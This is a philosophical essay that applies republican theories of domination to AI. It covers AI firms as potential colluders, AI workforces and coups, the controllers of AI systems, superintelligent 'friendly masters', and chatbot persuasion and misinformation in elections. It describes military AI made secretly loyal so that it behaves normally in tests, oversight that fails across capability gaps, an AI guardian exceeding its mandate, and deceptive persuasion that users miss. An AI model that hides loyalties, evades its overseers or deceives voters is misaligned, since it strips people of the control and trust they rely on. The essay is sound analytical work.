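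People shape their conduct by how they expect a powerful party to respond, so the party can affect what they do without acting. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom described something similar between governments and business. Governments need firms to invest and hire but cannot simply order them to, and voters punish governments when jobs disappear. Officials therefore try not to damage business confidence, and may drop a proposal before any company complains about it.

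A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If the clerk has not struck off any bidder in thirty years, he may be honest, or the traders may have taken care never to give him a reason. An auditor who examined only the sales would see the same thing either way. To tell the difference, she would have to look for lawsuits that nobody brought and candidates who never stood, which are much harder to count.

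These effects also matter to people who reject the republican idea of freedom. They can regret that the fishmonger has lost the price of a van and that the town has lost a possible councillor without thinking that an unused power is bad in itself.

But people can be dominated without adapting, since the clerk would dominate the traders even if they had no idea what he could do. People may also adapt to a power that no longer exists. If the council took away the clerk's powers without telling anyone, the traders would probably keep giving him a good price on fish.

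In Lindblom's example, the officials are adapting to thousands of firms, each making its own investment decisions. Perhaps no single firm could do much to the officials, and the firms need not have agreed on anything. If only an agent can dominate, it is unclear whether anyone in the example does.

### Does a people that can check its government dominate its members?

Republicans say that a state does not dominate its citizens if the people together can check it. Simpson replies that a people strong enough to check the state is also strong enough to crush any individual, and that nobody is left to protect her from it. Simpson thinks republicans are therefore committed by their own view to finding domination everywhere.

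Simpson starts with three masters and a slave. No master can coerce the slave alone, but any two can. In one version, one master is ready to attack and the other two are kind. Simpson thinks that each kind master plainly dominates the slave, because the attack would go ahead if either of them changed their mind. In another version, all three are kind. Simpson argues that the masters still dominate the slave together. The slave would still be wise to keep on good terms with them, and only their own wills restrain them. Republicans say that such restraint is not enough to make anyone free.

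In a more realistic example from Simpson, a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, mobs lynched Dalits for this. But every villager now sincerely rejects caste, and the man at the well does not think about the danger. Simpson says republicans must conclude that he is still unfree, because only the villagers' beliefs have changed.

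Simpson argues that groups often have powers before they act, in answer to the possible objection that the three kind masters have no power as a group until they get together. When holidaymakers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, together they can save him, even though they have not yet formed a human chain and none of them could do it alone. The people's power to resist a bad government is like this, since nobody can carry out a revolution alone.

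Republicans face a dilemma over whether people who could act together already have power as a group. If they do, the masters dominate the slave, but any crowd that could gang up on a person also dominates that person. If they don't, the people have no power to check the state, so the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that we cannot be free without relying on other people's civic virtue, as the older republican tradition held.

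Kolodny asks whether you would suffer interference if every other will, individual or collective, decided to interfere with you. The answer seems to be yes. He adds that a people with the power to check the state would not need to attack anyone itself. It could lift its check, and the state would attack them instead.

### Groups that make plans and groups that follow them

Lovett and Pettit reply to Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom* by distinguishing several kinds of group. Consumers who together push up the price of bread are a mere multitude, with no common purpose. A corporation is a group agent, organised to form judgements and pursue aims in situations nobody foresaw. Teams, such as the people who join a boycott, fall between these two and act together for a limited purpose.

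They then ask what people need before they can act as a team. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening, and two of her neighbours each want to attack her but could only do it together. To act together, they must both want to attack her, know that the other wants to, and understand that this knowledge is mutual. They must also share a plan, such as where and when to meet. Neither can easily sound out the other, who might turn out to be decent and report him.

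Lovett and Pettit call a group a capable team if its members lack only a shared wish to act. If they came to want the same thing, they would all know it, and they would know what to do or at least how to get together and decide. A capable team can dominate people without doing anything. For example, the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century dominated a black man who walked in, because each knew that the others would back him if he told the man to leave. The jogger's neighbours are only a potential team, and do not dominate her.

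On this view, the people of a healthy democracy are a capable team against a government that breaks the constitution, because they have civic groups, traditions of protest and good reason to expect one another's support. They are not a capable team against a citizen picked at random, because most would probably oppose anyone who tried to organise an attack on that person.

Pettit's 2026 paper develops this into a distinction between plan-making and plan-taking groups. A town council that tries to reduce dangers to the public is a plan-making group, because it can work out what to do in new circumstances. The lifesavers it hires are a plan-taking group. They have a set response for a swimmer caught in a current and another for one with cramp, and they use whichever fits. Pettit thinks that the people check their government as a plan-taking group. The constitution gives them plans for voting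 and for contesting decisions, but no plan for persecuting one of their members. Similarly, following the rules of the road enables drivers to avoid collisions together, but not to attack cyclists together.

Pettit answers Kolodny in the same way. People can have a plan for checking the state without having a plan to stop. They could also stop without a plan, simply by losing interest. The state would then come to dominate them, but that would not mean they had been dominating anybody.

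The reply succeeds against Simpson's claim that domination is everywhere, because most groups of strangers couldn't act on a shared wish even if they had one. It is weaker for small groups and groups that have a history. Lovett and Pettit accept that three masters might easily reach an understanding, and that the slave may then have every reason to fear them. They say he is afraid because the masters will probably form a team, not because they already have power over him. This position is consistent, but it may not reassure the slave much.

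Lovett and Pettit also say that memories of successful protest give a people blueprints for resisting its government. If so, memories of lynching may be a blueprint too. The villagers around the well have given up the wish to attack, but they may still know exactly how it is done and who used to start it. If they would also recognise the wish in one another should it return, they are a capable team, and Simpson is right about the Dalit even if he is wrong about people in general. (Simpson published a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019).)

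### The mugger and the structure behind him

Gädeke reaches a similar limit on domination with a different argument, about an armed mugger waiting in a park at dusk. If a capacity to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger seems to dominate everyone he could shoot, including a man on the grass who has not noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, domination begins to look like ordinary interference. Pettit narrows the group to people the mugger knows he could attack, but Gädeke thinks this does not resolve the dilemma.

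Gädeke's solution, like Laborde's, is to require a robust capacity, meaning one backed by laws or shared norms. A mugger whom any passer-by would stop has only an opportunistic capacity. A slave may be stronger and cleverer than his master, but the law turns whatever strength the master has into lasting power. Informal norms can do the same. Gädeke imagines a society that outlaws rape but treats a woman's refusal as part of flirting and blames her if she complains. Any man there has robust power over women, whether or not he uses it.

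Gädeke also recognises systemic domination, in which norms disempower people beyond their relation to any particular dominator. Pettit would say that a woman in a sexist society who avoids all dealings with men is at risk of domination but not yet dominated. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that Gädeke's account better captures complaints where one cannot point to a superior individual.

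In Ashby, the clerk has a robust power because the council gave him his office, the traders accept his list, and the bailiffs act on what he tells them. A thief who finds the office unlocked on the night before the sale could swap two of the envelopes, but on Gädeke's account he has only an opportunity and doesn't dominate anybody.

That seems less convincing for procedures than for muggings. The mugger's power ends when he leaves the park, but a few minutes with the envelopes could decide who trades in Ashby for a year, and one night with the ballot boxes could decide who governs for several. Town officials who would have arrested the thief will unknowingly enforce the result he chose. Brief access can be enough to dominate a procedure, as Pettit's wider definition allows. Gädeke's distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. A better lock would keep the thief out, but the clerk has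 a key, so the council would have to change what his office allows him to do.

### AI firms that have no joint plan

Companies that develop AI could be in a similar position to Simpson's masters. Imagine that three firms supply the AI systems that almost every political campaign in a country uses to write to voters and organise volunteers. No single firm could silence a party, because the party would switch to another. But if all three refused, the party could hardly campaign. The firms compete and have no plan to refuse a party together.

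Simpson would say that the three firms already dominate the party. His test is whether the party would suffer interference if all three decided to act together while everybody else's will stayed the same, and it would. On Lovett and Pettit's view, the answer depends on further facts about the firms. Perhaps no chief executive would dare suggest acting together, because she would expect a rival to report her to the press or the competition authority. In that case the firms are only a potential team, and the party should worry about them in proportion to the chance that they become a capable one.

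Lovett and Pettit's view seems right here, but three firms are more like the three masters than like a whole people. Their executives may know one another well and could make a plan in one meeting. The reply to Simpson also relies on accomplices being hard to find, which may matter less to a firm whose AI systems can replace human cooperation.

Joint arrangements that firms make for good reasons could also bring them closer to being a capable team. Suppose the three firms agree to cut off any customer that one of them catches building a weapon. They are now a plan-taking group, like the lifesavers. Pettit says lifesavers would dominate the swimmers on their beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Similarly, if the firms can decide as they please which customers count as dangerous, they could use the same plan equally well against a political party. They would have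 much less power over others if the agreement defined the danger narrowly and an outside body could reverse a ban.

The party could also lose all three suppliers without anyone planning it. Each firm might drop the party separately because being associated with it had become bad for business, much as consumers move a price without coordinating. That could harm the party as much as a conspiracy would, and the country might want a law against it. But nobody would have been in a position to decide that the party should lose all three, so the firms would not have dominated it as a group. Lovett and Pettit would want the government to keep such groups from gaining that position by making it harder for them to team up, and the best time to do so is before the firms have a plan.

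## How control of AI becomes power, and who holds it

The three AI firms could cripple a political party only because campaigns had come to depend on their systems. A party that still relied on volunteers would have been much harder to silence, because that would have meant stopping thousands of people from knocking on doors. Much of the power that AI might give to those who control it comes from letting one system, and whoever directs it, do work that used to take many willing people.

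### People who could refuse

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that the need for other people's cooperation limits what a leader can attempt. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Anyone who leads an undertaking of that size has to persuade many people that it is good, or at least tolerable. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said the same about invading a country or launching a coup. She expects AI workforces to remove this limit.

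In republican terms, subordinates who might refuse an order are one check on a powerful person that does not depend on her own will. Suppose a finance minister would like to ruin three newspaper owners with endless tax audits. She needs inspectors to open the cases, a manager to approve them and bailiffs to seize the presses. Some might refuse, and one might tell the newspapers. If a single AI system under her direction did all their work, she could start the audits immediately. No law would have changed, and she might be far too decent to do it, but the owners would now depend on her goodwill to keep publishing.

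Hadshar expects AI to replace many kinds of work at once, unlike earlier machines such as the water mill, which replaced only people who ground flour. This would make it much easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire who wants more people to do something has to find willing ones with the right skills, and organisations become unwieldy beyond a certain size, whereas running another copy of an AI system takes only more computing power.

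The change would also weaken people who want to resist. Hadshar points out that nearly everyone has labour to sell and that nobody can take it from them, so they can always withhold it. If machines did all the work that mattered, a general strike would do a government very little harm. Lovett and Pettit's answer to the problem of the state relied on citizens who could act together against a government that broke the constitution. Those citizens might keep their civic groups and their memories of protest but no longer have any labour that the government needed.

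The need for human cooperation was never a dependable check on power. Slave owners and lynch mobs easily found helpers, and Laborde and Gädeke even define the most serious kind of domination by the backing that the dominator gets from laws, norms and other people. AI makes their definitions hard to apply, because a man with a large enough AI workforce might hold lasting power over people in a society that disapproved of him and would have refused to help. It would be strange to call his power a mere opportunity, so Laborde and Gädeke would probably have to count machines among his backers.

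### Coups with few accomplices

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, presumably partly because too many soldiers and officials would have to go along with them. Hadshar describes three ways someone could gain control of enough military AI systems to stage a coup without those people. A government might train the systems to obey the head of state personally rather than the law. Someone at a developer might make them secretly loyal to a small group, so that they behaved normally in tests and in service but would act for that group in a coup. Or a country or company with a large lead in hacking might take over many systems at once.

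Secret loyalties could also spread if AI systems with them help build the next generation. Hadshar accepts that all this may sound far-fetched, and hopes armies would test their systems carefully. But rivalry between countries could make armies rush, and a coup does not always take a large force, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it.

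Hadshar is mainly concerned with how likely such a seizure of power is and how much harm it would do. Pettit's account implies that people could lose their freedom years before a coup, or without one ever happening. Once an army's machines obey the president personally, and she knows it, she can overturn any election she loses. If she loses one and leaves office peacefully, the voters have still depended on her goodwill, as a slave depends on the goodwill of a kind master.

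### Elections and laws that no longer bind anyone

Power could also concentrate without a coup. Hadshar told Qureshi that she does not expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. In the scenario she imagines, party officials choose candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the companies running them. Most people have no job, so they vote for whoever offers the best handouts, and they are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe.

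Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who pay taxes and work better when they are healthy and educated. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. Change might also come too fast for elections every four years to have much effect on it. Courts and parliaments would still sit, and nobody would have broken a constitutional rule.

Some of this may not be domination. Hadshar admits confusion about whether to treat structural forces as adversaries even though they are not agents. Pettit would say they aren't dominators. Losing economic leverage exposes a people to domination, much as poverty exposes a worker to a bad employer, but somebody still has to be in a position to take advantage. In Hadshar's scenario, a small group is in that position because it already makes the decisions. If the same drift instead scattered power among thousands of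 firms and officials, none of whom could get their way alone, voters might be just as ineffective without being under anyone's power.

Hadshar's profile also contains a fictional scenario in which a company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a council that directs American AI development. Apex supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, executives at Apex and one other firm could seize the council, but they don't need to, because the advisers already tilt every important decision in the executives' favor. This tilting is interference because it misrepresents the council's options, so the executives are already using some of their power. Their power to seize the council is unused, and they would still have it if they stopped the tilting.

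### Rivals, chips and the limits of present systems

Hadshar herself gives many of the reasons for doubt. AI may turn out to be less capable than she fears. If AI speeds up AI research only a little, no developer will pull far ahead, and competition will keep strong models in many hands. Voters, journalists and most of the rich stand to lose from extreme concentration of power and will fight it if they see it coming. People who want to seize power may also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could act against them.

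Hadshar also told Qureshi that if AI never advanced beyond its December 2025 level, she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power, though she would still worry about companies with a lot of influence. AI systems have improved since then, but people still staff the world's armies and tax offices. So most of what Hadshar describes is, in Pettit's terms, possible power, and the right response is to make it less likely that anyone acquires it.

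AI workforces also need chips, buildings and electricity, and Hadshar grants that shortages of computing power would slow anyone trying to build such a workforce. This is a real check as long as suppliers can refuse. A developer planning a coup would have to worry about an electricity supplier that could cut it off. But if the supplier could do so whenever it liked, everyone who relied on the developer's systems would be at the supplier's mercy too. Hadshar includes firms in the chip supply chain among those that might end up with too much power.

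Rival developers are a check only if people can switch between them before the damage is done. A company that learns its supplier has been sabotaging it can switch to another, but switching is too late to help a candidate who learns this the day after the election. Rivals also do nothing to restrain a customer or an official who misuses a system that works exactly as he asks.

### Who controls an AI system

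A controller of an AI system is anyone who can decide what it does or who may use it. Most systems have several controllers. Suppose nearly all employers in a country hire through an agency called Fenwick, which uses an AI model to draw up shortlists. A developer called Calder trains the model and runs it on its own computers.

There are four main ways to change what the model does to applicants. Calder could train it to mark down anyone who has belonged to a union. Fenwick could add a written instruction to drop everyone over fifty, which the model would receive each time it ran. Calder could also send an update that replaced the model overnight with one that behaved differently. And whoever controls access could shut out an employer or an applicant altogether.

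| Controller | What it could change | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Calder, the developer | Training, updates and which customers have access | Law, outside audits, customers who can leave |
| Calder's chief executive | Anything the company can change, if staff obey | The board, the owners, staff who refuse |
| Fenwick, the operator | Instructions, and who may use its service | Law, limits that Calder sets, rival agencies |
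| The government | Any of these, if it can compel the companies | Courts, parliament, voters |
| An engineer at Calder | Whatever the engineer's login allows | Colleagues who review changes, logs, alarms |

All five are agents, and changing jobs is one of Pettit's basic liberties. Whether they dominate the applicants therefore depends on the other three parts of the test: whether they have the means to interfere, know that they have them, and face no obstacle but their own will.

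Calder probably passes if applicants can get a job only through Fenwick and no outsider can tell what the model has learned. Hadshar thinks secret loyalties could be very hard to find when one company's AI is far ahead of the rest, and a hidden prejudice against union members might be as well. Calder has much less power if its customers would notice and leave within a week.

Fenwick also passes, in a different way. It doesn't help the applicants that two companies have power over them, because each can interfere without the other's consent. Requiring both companies to agree to every update and every new instruction would help, since neither could then act alone, though they might still collude.

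A company's executives should be considered separately from the company, because its power may in practice be theirs. At a 2025 event reported by Harvard Kennedy School, the law professor Julie Cohen said that the founders of large technology companies had kept more than half of the votes. Going public therefore did little to restrain their personal power. She added that antitrust cases target the companies, not that personal power. Cohen was speaking of technology companies in general, and ownership varies among AI developers, so one would have to check who controls each.

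Even an executive who holds all the votes needs staff to carry out orders. If Calder's chief executive orders a bias against union members, engineers have to build it, and any of them could resign or call a reporter. This dependence on staff is an old check on power, and it could fail inside an AI developer sooner than anywhere else. Hadshar imagines companies replacing their employees with AI systems that are intensely loyal to a few people at the top. As the staff shrank, power once spread among several thousand people would pass to perhaps half a dozen.

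The government differs from the others because citizens may control how it interferes, for example when parliament forbids bias in hiring and a court orders Calder to comply. A minister who could secretly order Calder to change the model would escape that control. Measures against one controller can strengthen another, as Hadshar told Qureshi. Government oversight makes it harder for a developer to seize power but also makes it easier for officials to abuse theirs.

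The engineer has the least secure power, since she may be able to alter the model on Friday and lose her access on Monday. But brief access can be enough, as with the envelopes in Ashby, because a change made in an hour could determine for months who is hired. A hacker outside the company has as much power as she does only after he breaks in.

### What a developer learns by testing

Developers often have to test a model to find out what it can do. Suppose the developer Calder discovers that its newest model can break into the software that most of the country's newspapers use, and that nobody could stop Calder from using the model to silence them. On Pettit's account, Calder had only a material power over the press until it knew this. It seems to follow that Calder came to dominate journalists by testing its model. Pettit does not discuss such tests, so this is an inference from what he says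 about agents who don't know what they can do.

Because of the discovery, somebody at Calder can decide in April to silence the newspapers, which nobody there could have done in February. Counting this change makes a careful developer come out worse than a careless one, which looks perverse. But it would be odd to leave it out of a theory about being subject to other people's decisions.

The theory also does not recommend that Calder remain ignorant of what its model can do. Lovett and Pettit want societies to maximise expected non-domination, and a customer or a thief may be the first to find an ability that Calder has overlooked. If Calder tests the model, tells a regulator that can stop any misuse, and then fixes the problem, journalists are under Calder's power briefly or not at all. They are worse off if the chief executive and two friends keep the result to themselves. Republicans therefore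 have good reason to care about who sees a test result, as well as whether the model is tested.

A developer that refuses to test its model because it would rather not know the result is a harder case, similar to the neighbour who could easily have a key cut. If a company suspects that its model can do something and could confirm it in an afternoon, it is ignorant only by choice, and Pettit could reasonably say that it already has the power. That stretches his condition a little, but it removes the incentive not to test.

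Pettit's account still has an awkward result when nobody at a company suspects what its model can do. If two companies owned identical models, only the one that happened to run the right test would dominate anyone. Those who find this absurd will side with Kolodny, who doubts that ignorance makes such a difference. The result seems tolerable, because people still have reason to worry that the other company will find out.

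### Could an AI system be the master?

In all these cases the AI system is an instrument, like the keys to a flat. But Pettit defines an agent as something that reliably pursues goals, and his definition doesn't require a biological body or consciousness. A program that scores job applications out of ten hardly meets it, but an AI system that can plan, notice that a plan has failed and try another seems to meet it as well as a town council does.

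In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field, have since concentrated on making sure it would be friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects that if a superintelligence could do as it liked with people, they would be unfree however well it treated them, just as the pets of kind owners are still pets. He doesn't claim to know whether superintelligence is coming.

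Sparrow argues that a friendly AI wouldn't leave people free just by asking what they wanted and acting only on that. A government is compatible with freedom if it listens to its citizens and they can check it when it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People who write about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one, so even if it listened to everyone, it could stop whenever it chose.

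Sparrow then considers an AI that would never want to harm anyone. He argues that people would still depend on its will, because it could harm them if it wanted to. For people to be free, the AI would have to be *unable* to act against human interests, presumably because of hardwired limits on what it could want. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine that had them would be an agent. Fixed motives could also do harm, since the machine would keep serving its original idea of human interests even if people came to disagree with that idea.

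Pettit's view separates what an agent wants from everything else that holds it back, which makes it hard to say what the view implies about such a machine. If the limit on the machine's desires counts as an external restraint, the machine has no power to harm anyone, but if the limit is just a fact about what the machine wants, the machine dominates everybody. The same puzzle arose over people who are too squeamish to interfere with others. But a machine can be retrained, and if its developer could remove the limit next week, people depend on the developer's will, whether or not the machine itself dominates them.

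Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument also implies that people should hope God doesn't exist. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere with anybody, and nobody could overthrow God or deal with God as an equal. Those who hope that God exists must therefore think the argument is flawed. Luck also doubts that hardwired limits would stop a machine from being an agent, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

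Luck thinks the mistake is to assume that people should want to be completely free. Luck imagines two futures. In the first, humanity has been corrupted by luxury and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. A friendly AI cannot prevent this because it cannot act against human interests. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it intervenes. Luck argues that the second future is better, even though its AI dominates people. On this view, people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when this is right. Parents hold a similar power over their children, and few people want to abolish it.

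The comparison with God will persuade only people who would welcome such a God, and a determined republican can accept the conclusion that Luck finds embarrassing. The argument from the two futures is better. On that argument, Sparrow is right that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but this doesn't settle whether to want one. Pettit's definition allows for that because it is purely descriptive.

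But Luck's example shows only that somebody ought to be able to stop an atrocity. Police officers can stop a murder without being free to do whatever they like to everyone in the city, so one would need a further reason to think that only an unchecked power could stop an atrocity. Parents' power is also temporary, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus, whom Luck cites in its defence, wants children to grow up under as little domination as possible. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right sort of dominator anyway.

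### Domination by ordinary systems, and the gap in ability

Maas (2025) argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that AI systems already dominate every citizen of a digital society, even without superintelligence. People's basic liberties increasingly depend on these systems, including some that look harmless, and regulation is too weak for anyone to hold the systems to account. Maas blames this domination on an "innovation-friendly" approach to regulation.

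Maas's argument doesn't fit Pettit's account well if it means that the systems themselves are the masters. A program that ranks job applications has no will for anyone to depend on and no knowledge of its own powers. People who rely on a faulty program that nobody supervises run a serious risk, much like the voters in Easton with their unreliable machines. A developer, operator or official who could use the program against them at will dominates them. Maas's argument is much stronger as a claim about whoever controls the systems. Weak regulation can leave a company's power unchecked, and when everybody uses the company's system, it has that power over everybody.

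Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that superintelligence would raise a problem that better regulation could not solve. When an official dominates people, the republican remedy is to narrow the official's powers, improve oversight or replace the official. This remedy would fail if a machine dominated people because it was so much more able than they are, since any institution they set up would face the same difference in ability.

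Rost tests this on an imaginary AI authority with a strictly limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumes that the AI tries to do its job, but thinks its overseers would still fail. A central bank may explain itself badly and still answer to legislators who can see that prices are rising and can replace its governor. These checks are independent, so one can work when another doesn't. If overseers could not evaluate the AI, the checks would all weaken together, because each relies on somebody being able to judge how well the AI is doing.

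The point about checks failing together is the most useful part of the argument, and Rost thinks it applies to present systems wherever their abilities grow faster than people's means of understanding them. The conclusion about superintelligence is less informative. It is partly true by definition that the ordinary mechanisms of oversight fail across a "radical" gap in ability, because Rost calls a gap radical once it is wide enough to break them. How wide that is remains a factual question. People also control some things they don't understand. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can refuse an operation, as long as the surgeon will respect the refusal.

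### A guardian for fair procedures

Suppose a country builds an AI system to protect its elections, markets and courts from tampering. The system monitors the voter rolls, the stock exchange and the court files, and it can freeze anything it classifies as fraudulent. In ten years it has stopped four frauds and made no mistakes.

To stop a fraud by the head of the election office, the guardian needs a power that this official cannot override. But the same power would let the guardian freeze honest results in a few close districts and so choose the government. If nobody can overrule it, voters depend on its good behaviour, as lottery players depended on the organiser who could swap the winning ticket. They also depend on anybody who can retrain it. The guardian has replaced one unchecked power over the procedures with another, though the new one may be much less likely to do harm.

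In 1997 Pettit wondered whether his republic was beyond human abilities, and whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could keep it going. Luck suggests that Pettit's own intuitions may therefore be more compatible with AI rule than Sparrow's. This is doubtful, because officials in Pettit's republic must answer to the citizens as well as resist corruption. A machine might make an excellent official on those terms, but an incorruptible guardian that answers to nobody is closer to the kind master.

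Hadshar told Qureshi that a well-meaning developer might build a secret loyalty into the AI systems it sells to a government, so that it could disable them if officials tried to seize power. Audits that search for secret loyalties would remove this protection along with the dangerous loyalties. She doesn't endorse the scheme, and republicans have a strong reason to reject it. The developer could disable the government's systems for any reason, and the public could not check a power it didn't know about.

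A country could try to give its guardian a narrow mandate, as with the AI authority that Rost imagines. Rost thinks the limits would tend to loosen. Legislators would hand more work to a system that had done well, and if it exceeded its mandate in an emergency and saved lives, they would probably approve afterwards. Rost suggests that several AI systems might check one another instead. That would help if the systems were independent, but copies of one model might act together with very little planning, and a single developer might be able to retrain them all.

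The guardian would have far less power if it could only delay a result until a court had ruled. The judges would then have to establish whether there had been fraud. If they could do that only by asking the guardian, the guardian would still be making the decision.

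## Power over elections

A guardian that can freeze results would control an election when the votes are counted. Whoever controls a popular AI assistant could affect the election much earlier, while people are learning how to vote and deciding whom to vote for.

On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. The researchers behind this experiment estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes. In 2014, Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, asked what would happen if Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, wanted one candidate to win and sent the reminder only to that candidate's likely supporters. This might decide a close race, and people outside the company might never find out.

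By Pettit's definition, Zuckerberg would not have interfered with any voter. Users who got no reminder could still vote, and those who got one learned nothing false. But he could have altered the result in a way no other citizen could. An AI assistant could give its controller the same power over turnout. It could also give its controller cruder powers, because it can misinform people about how to vote, argue with them about whom to vote for, and refuse to work for a campaign.

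### Wrong answers about how to vote

Misinforming voters is interference because it misrepresents their options. An AI assistant interferes in this way if it gives a voter a false registration deadline, just as the clerk of Ashby would by giving a trader the wrong date for bids.

AI assistants gave some wrong answers about voting before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, apparently by accident. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

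Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the tests through a programming interface. The researchers said they had compared the interface with the ordinary web version and found similar results.

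AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that in a separate test of eight models by the start-up Forum AI, almost 40% of answers to election questions contained at least one factual error. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. The nonprofit found clear factual errors in only 5.1% of answers overall, so the two groups probably asked different questions or counted errors differently.

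Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a mid-October survey of 5,273 American adults, allows a crude estimate of how many voters such mistakes would reach. Only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections, and 40% of those, or 3.2% of adults, wanted to know how to register, where to vote or how to vote by post. If each of them asked one question and 5.9% of the answers were seriously misleading, about one adult in 530 would have received a harmful answer, though many of those people would have checked elsewhere before acting on it.

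Mistakes of this kind, like the faulty machines in Easton, harm supporters of every party, and nobody intends the harm. But a controller who could guess how each user was likely to vote could give wrong deadlines only to one side's supporters. The harm would then no longer cancel out, and the false deadlines could be passed off as ordinary mistakes.

Outsiders can sometimes exploit an assistant too. In late October a false allegation of sexual misconduct against a Senate candidate in Texas spread online, with signs of a Russian disinformation campaign. NewsGuard, which tracks disinformation, found that two Google tools and Copilot repeated it. When AFP tried again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Unlike the company that runs the tool, people who plant a story therefore depend on the tool picking it up and on nobody correcting it.

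### Persuasion in conversation

Arguing for a candidate is not in itself interference, because a voter who hears a good argument keeps all her options and may understand them better. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, but it is hard to say whether selective truth-telling also counts. For Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter asked Claude about a California ballot measure on campaign finance. Claude gave much useful information but summed the measure up as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was really about the influence of big money. A controller could deliberately slant a summary like this without including a false sentence.

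Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually achieves. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

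The chatbots had more effect on people who initially opposed the candidate the chatbot supported. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their 2025 elections, opposing voters moved by about 10 points.

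The American figures measure support for a candidate rather than votes. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump, and only people who were nearly undecided are likely to switch.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes a model persuasive, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Personalising the messages and using larger models mattered less. Similarly, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored or interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A controller may therefore need to know very little about individual voters to persuade them. The developer also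 controls the model's training, which a campaign that rents the model may have no access to.

The changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive combination shifted opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

Newer models can also out-argue very good human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

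The AI models outperformed randomly recruited people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions and had spent about eight paid hours on research. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The models seem to have outperformed the debaters because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were very poor at telling when a partner had made things up. So a controller who didn't care about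 the truth could persuade users by deception, which is interference, and most of them wouldn't notice.

In the fourth experiment, AI models and canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI model raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers, and none was choosing a candidate.

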